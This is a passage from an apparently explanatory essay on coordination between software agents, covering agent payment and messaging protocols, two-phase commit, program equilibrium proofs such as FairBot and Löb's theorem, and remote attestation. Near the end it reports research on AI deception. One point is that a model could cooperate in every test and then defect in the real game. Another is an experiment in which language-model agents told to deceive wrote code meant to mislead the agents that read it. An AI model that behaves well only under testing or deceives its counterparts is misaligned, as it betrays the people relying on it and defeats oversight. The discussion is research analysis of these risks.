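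For long tasks, the server can send updates to a web address that the buyer has registered. The server must try to deliver each update at least once, and the buyer must acknowledge each one it receives. The server may retry, so an update can arrive twice, but the server may also give up after repeated failures. The specification forbids relying on messages to deliver critical information. The buyer can instead ask the server for the current state of the task, as the boatbuilder asks the dealer in two-phase commit.

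A2A does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. If the boatbuilder accepts the order and the dealer then refuses, the buyer may be left with a boat that has no engine. The buyer therefore needs a way to reserve the boat before ordering it. A2A's core operations let agents send messages and look up, follow or cancel tasks, but none makes two tasks succeed or fail together. The application has to add votes and decisions, perhaps through an A2A extension. For example, a seller could reserve its goods and leave the task in the "input required" state until the buyer sends its decision.

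The application must also ensure that votes survive a crash. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) warns that the default software keeps tasks in memory, where a restart erases them. A boatbuilder that lost its "yes" vote this way could sell the boat to someone else while the buyer was recording "commit".

Some agents are also offline much of the time. Chapman (2026), in *Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, proposes that a server refuse messages for a sleeping agent with a standard error, "agent_asleep", and queue them in some cases. The sender then knows that the agent is asleep and the message wasn't lost. Chapman also wants agents that wake up to check that queued messages are genuine and have not expired. This would stop a dealer from acting on a "commit" that arrives after its reservation has run out. The proposal is one person's draft and not yet a standard.

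A2A also lets agents sign the "cards" in which they describe themselves. Ghumare explains that the signature shows nobody has changed the card, but the buyer still has to decide whether to trust the organization that holds the key. Separate protocols handle payment.

### Signed mandates: the Agent Payments Protocol

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases by a shopping agent. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that is using it as one starting point for standards on agent-initiated commerce.

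To sell the boat through AP2, the boatbuilder signs a "checkout" that lists the goods and the price. The buyer answers with two signed mandates. One shows the boatbuilder that the shopping agent may make this purchase, and the other shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a fingerprint of the checkout, so nobody can reuse them for other goods or another price.

If the human buyer is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise they sign "open" mandates beforehand, which limit what the agent may buy and name the key it must sign with. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so deterministic code must check the mandates, even when a language model handles the conversation.

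The boatbuilder must return a receipt whether it accepts or rejects the purchase, and the payment processor must return a signed one. An agent that has presented an open mandate may not present another until it receives a rejection, a rule meant to stop it from approving several purchases with one authorization. If the rejection is lost, the agent has to wait, as a seller does in two-phase commit. The rule constrains the shopping agent, the party AP2 trusts least, so the companies that check mandates would be wise to keep track of the ones they have seen.

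These records also leave a gap in what the parties know. Once the boatbuilder has the mandate, it can prove that the buyer authorized the purchase. Until the receipt arrives, the buyer can prove only that the boatbuilder offered these terms, because the boatbuilder could still have rejected the mandate. And the boatbuilder can't know just from sending the receipt that the buyer got it.

The engine requires a second checkout with separate mandates and receipts, and AP2 does not link the two purchases. Developers can define new kinds of limits for open mandates, so they could make the boat purchase valid only with the engine dealer's signed acceptance. But if the engine purchase also required the boatbuilder's acceptance, each seller would wait for the other. To avoid this, the sellers would first have to sign conditional promises, which work like the votes in two-phase commit.

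In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user and each company saw and approved. AP2 specifies how to check that they belong together, but not who decides the dispute, how long anyone must keep the records or how to obtain them. It also doesn't cover cases where one shopping agent passes its mandate to another.

In *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents, Stone (2026) argues that every earlier design for agent commerce implicitly treats valid cryptographic proof as proof that the parties have fulfilled the contract. That claim is too strong for AP2, which offers its records only as evidence. But the distinction between valid proof and fulfillment is important, because all the signatures in the boat deal can be valid even if the engine doesn't fit the hull.

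The table matches the tasks in such a deal with the knowledge they require and a mechanism that can provide it.

| Task | Required state of knowledge | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the deal can go ahead | The coordinator knows that everyone is ready | Votes from all parties, with the goods in reserve |
| Carry out one's own part | The party knows that everyone is ready and that the decision is "commit" | The coordinator's decision, saved to disk and repeated until it arrives |
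| Delete the record of the decision | The coordinator knows that everyone knows the decision | Acknowledgements from all parties |
| If one party commits, all do at some time | Eventual common knowledge of the decision | Two-phase commit, if crashed agents recover and repeated messages get through |
| Finish without a crashed coordinator | Before committing, a party knows that everyone knows that all are ready | Three-phase commit, if the parties can tell a crash from a delay |
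| Swap signatures fairly | The third party knows that everyone has signed | Escrow, or gradual exchange for approximate fairness |
| All rely on a contract within Δ, including agents that join later | The variant of ε-common knowledge that lasts, among honest agents | A public ledger with consistency and weak growth |
| A contract takes effect for everyone at one instant | Common knowledge | A third party, a global clock and a known limit on delay |
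| Prove a promise in a later dispute | The judge knows who signed what | Signed mandates and receipts |

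## Commitments checked by reading the other agent's program

A signed promise can serve as evidence after an agent has broken its word. If the agent is a program, it could instead show the other side beforehand the code that will decide what it does. This would help most where each agent gains by breaking its word, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a version in which two players each choose between taking $1 and giving the other player $3. Giving counts as cooperating and taking as defecting. The table lists player A's payoff first.

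| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate does best by cooperating too. In the game considered here, by contrast, an agent earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, even if they have common knowledge of a plan to cooperate.

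### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has the players submit programs instead of choosing actions. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before it picks an action. Two programs are a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz gives this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

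Suppose a program cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets $3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most $1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and nobody enforces a contract. McAfee had found this program in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

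Programs like this can support many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that players can reach any average payoffs that some choice of strategies produces, as long as each player gets at least as much as it would if the others tried to minimize its payoff. For example, B could always cooperate while A cooperates 60% of the time. A then averages $3.40 and B $1.80, and B accepts this because any other program would earn it at most $1.

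The method's weakness is that the texts must match exactly. Two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one has the same rule written differently, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

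### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that responds to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can describe programs because any program can be encoded as a number. As long as these axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

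It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. The first cooperates if it can prove that the second will, which depends on what the second can prove about the first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

*If a system of axioms proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X.*

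Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The argument then has five steps:

1. The code of the two programs shows that if A is provable, B is true, and that if B is provable, A is true.
2. So if both A and B are provable, both are true.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each of them separately.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give "if 'A and B' is provable, then 'A and B' is true", and the axioms are strong enough to prove this.
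5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the axioms prove "if X is provable, then X is true", and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then X is true". If L is provable, the axioms also prove that L is provable, because the proof can be checked using the axioms. Combining this with L gives a proof of X, so X is true by the assumption. This argument proves "if L is provable, then X is true", which is L. L is therefore provable, and X follows.

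The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also consider FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. By the same reasoning as before, two of these programs each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns FairBot into its mirror image and vice versa, and turns every proof into one of equal length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it defects and the mirror image cooperates.

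FairBot as described is not quite a program, because no algorithm can always tell whether a proof exists. In 2019 Andrew Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate when each considers only proofs up to a certain length, say a million characters, as long as both limits are large enough, and the limits can differ. With a limit, FairBot always finishes, but trying every proof up to that length would take impossibly long. Duclaux and colleagues therefore worked out what the programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked proof in about two months.

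A limit on proof length causes trouble when one program has to prove that another's proof search will fail. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so misses the extra dollar it could get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. If the other program is a FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search would find nothing. Such a proof may be longer than the limit, and Duclaux and colleagues trace several undecided outcomes to an open question about how long proofs of this kind must be.

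### Cooperating by simulation

An agent could also simply run the other program and copy what it does. But if both agents do this, A runs B, which runs A, which runs B, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small change:

*With a small probability ε, cooperate at once. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its action.*

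Every new simulation has the same chance ε of stopping, so the chance that the chain continues beyond n programs is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average and has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of going beyond 200. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, the one that ran it copies this, and so on back to the two real players, who therefore always cooperate with each other.

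A player who instead submits a program that always defects gets $4 with probability ε and $1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε dollars. This is no better than $3 as long as ε is at most 2/3. With ε = 0.05, the average is $1.15.

This program works even against software that nobody can prove anything about. Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that it also cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can tell from the code that the simulating program will cooperate if FairBot does, and by Löb's theorem that is enough for FairBot to prove that the simulating program will cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates if it tolerates the small chance that the simulating program cooperates with a defector. The program that accepts only exact copies of itself cooperates with none of these programs.

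With three players, the simulations may multiply forever if ε is below one half. Each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is then more than one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by letting all the programs read one shared sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines beforehand how many levels of simulation there will be, and each level passes a shortened sequence to the next, so the process has to end. These programs can then achieve any payoffs that are strictly better for every player than being punished. No simulation-based programs can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's can without the shared sequence.

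### Where the common knowledge comes from

These programs rely on common knowledge as well as self-reference, though none of them works through the levels of "A knows that B knows". The rules of the game supply the common knowledge before the programs start, by guaranteeing that each program receives the other's true and complete text in every possible run. The pair of texts is therefore common knowledge between the programs, just as a public event would be.

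Suppose instead that each program's copy of the other's text is lost one time in ten, and that a program that receives nothing defects. Two of Tennenholtz's programs then both cooperate in 81% of games, and only one cooperates in 18%. They average $2.80 each, and a player who submits something else still gets at most $1, so submitting these programs remains an equilibrium. But like the two generals, the programs have no guarantee that neither will act alone. FairBot could still prove that the other program cooperates if it receives FairBot's text, but not that it will cooperate, because the text may be lost.

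Self-reference serves a different purpose, which is to avoid an infinite regress. Even when it can read both programs, FairBot seems to need a proof that the other proves that it proves, and so on. Duclaux and colleagues note that no proof of limited length could contain such a regress. Löb's theorem replaces it with one finite proof, much as the equation X = E(φ and X) replaces the endless list of levels. The simulating programs do go through the levels, but only a finite number each time. Their chain ends in a program that cooperates unconditionally, which the others copy, whereas the generals' chain ends in a case where nobody wants to attack, which holds everyone back.

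The rules also guarantee that both programs finish, that the players have agreed on a programming language, and that the computer carries out whatever the programs decide. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Critch, Dennis and Russell, likewise assumes that each side can fully see the other's true operating procedures. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code notably artificial.

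The people who submit the programs must choose them without seeing each other's. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so each programmer has to guess what the other will submit. To use Tennenholtz's program, they must agree on every character of it. FairBot makes coordination easier because it cooperates with many different programs. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations made up of eight kinds of program, including FairBot with a length limit, and the kinds that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation under their main assumption about the open question on proof lengths, and 95.9% did under the opposite assumption. This shows that cooperation can spread among players who adapt over time, but it doesn't help two strangers choose what to submit for a single game.

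### When the program is a language model

A language model's weights are a program that a computer can run, but reading billions of numbers does not show what the model will do. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If so, FairBot would find no proof that the model will cooperate, and would defect.

An agent can simulate a model without understanding its weights, but it needs everything else that affects the model's choice, including the prompt, any stored notes and the results of any tools the model uses. The model must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real game. In Cooper and colleagues' construction, simulated programs receive inputs that don't reveal whether they are in a simulation, but a language-model agent that can look up the date or check its bank balance may be able to find out.

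Sampling adds another problem. If a model cooperates in 90% of runs, and its partner simulates it once and copies the result, the two agents will choose different actions 18% of the time, because the simulation and the real game are separate samples. They could avoid this by drawing their random numbers from a source that both can read. Cooper and colleagues' programs can detect whether a simulated program has used private random numbers, and can punish it if it has.

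The most basic problem is that the program an agent shows may not be the one it runs. Duclaux and colleagues model agents that receive only partial information about each other's programs. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it submits, it could switch to one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither player randomizes over programs, are the pure equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. Testing a model has the same limit, because if the real game is recognisably different from the tests, a player can submit a model that cooperates in every test and defects in the real game.

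### What remote attestation can prove

Remote attestation is a way to check from a distance which program a computer has loaded. It relies on a chip that contains a secret key, for which the manufacturer vouches. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip loads the program into protected memory and computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The other party sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
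3. The chip signs the fingerprint together with this number.
4. The other party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has read.

If the program also creates a private key in protected memory and the signed report includes the matching public key, the other party can tell which later messages come from that program.

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded this exact program, but not what the program will do, so predicting a language model's behavior is still a problem. The report does not extend to files the program reads later, and the fingerprint must cover the prompt and the surrounding software as well as the weights. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, since anyone who extracts the chip's key can sign false reports.

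The owner can also act without the program. An owner could show a cooperative agent running on an attested chip, then switch it off or follow a different agent's advice. The report is evidence of a commitment only if the action has to go through the attested program, for example because only that program holds the key to the money.

Tennenholtz's program needs only the other program's fingerprint. Two companies could therefore compare fingerprints to check that their agents are identical while keeping their weights secret, and ordinary code could then make both agents cooperate. FairBot and the simulating programs need the other program's full contents.

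Attestation reports are also messages, so after A has checked B's report, A may not know whether its own report reached B. The closest match to Tennenholtz's computer is a single attested machine that receives both programs, runs them and carries out both actions in one step. It would work like an escrow agent whose code both sides can read, but its operator could still turn it off.

### Language models that write programs for each other to read

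A language-model agent can avoid some of these problems by writing a short program to play for it. The other agent then has to understand a page of code instead of a neural network. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can read such code and what kind of programs they write themselves.

For the reading test, they collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers also tested versions without comments or informative class names, and versions in which random strings replaced all the names. Some of the results were:

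| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small effect of scrambling suggests that the better models followed the code's logic rather than just recognising the name of a famous strategy. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But even the best model tested misjudged about one program in eight. The task was also easier than FairBot's, because the opponent was fixed and did not read other programs' code.

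*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. This would replace FairBot's proof with a judgement that can be wrong, so an agent relying on it could sometimes cooperate with an opponent that defects.

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second experiment, pairs of agents running Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each program received the other's code as input and played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a game of collecting coins on a grid. The agents then saw the results, read each other's latest program and wrote new ones, until each agent had written ten. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

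GPT-4o classified the programs, and only the deceptive agents often wrote code that it labeled as meant mainly to mislead its reader. They took moderate advantage of the cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type would spread if the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

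These results are weak evidence that agents can cooperate by reading each other's code. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first game and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without access to the other program's code. A single round between programs that have never played each other would be a better test, because each program could base its move only on the other's code.
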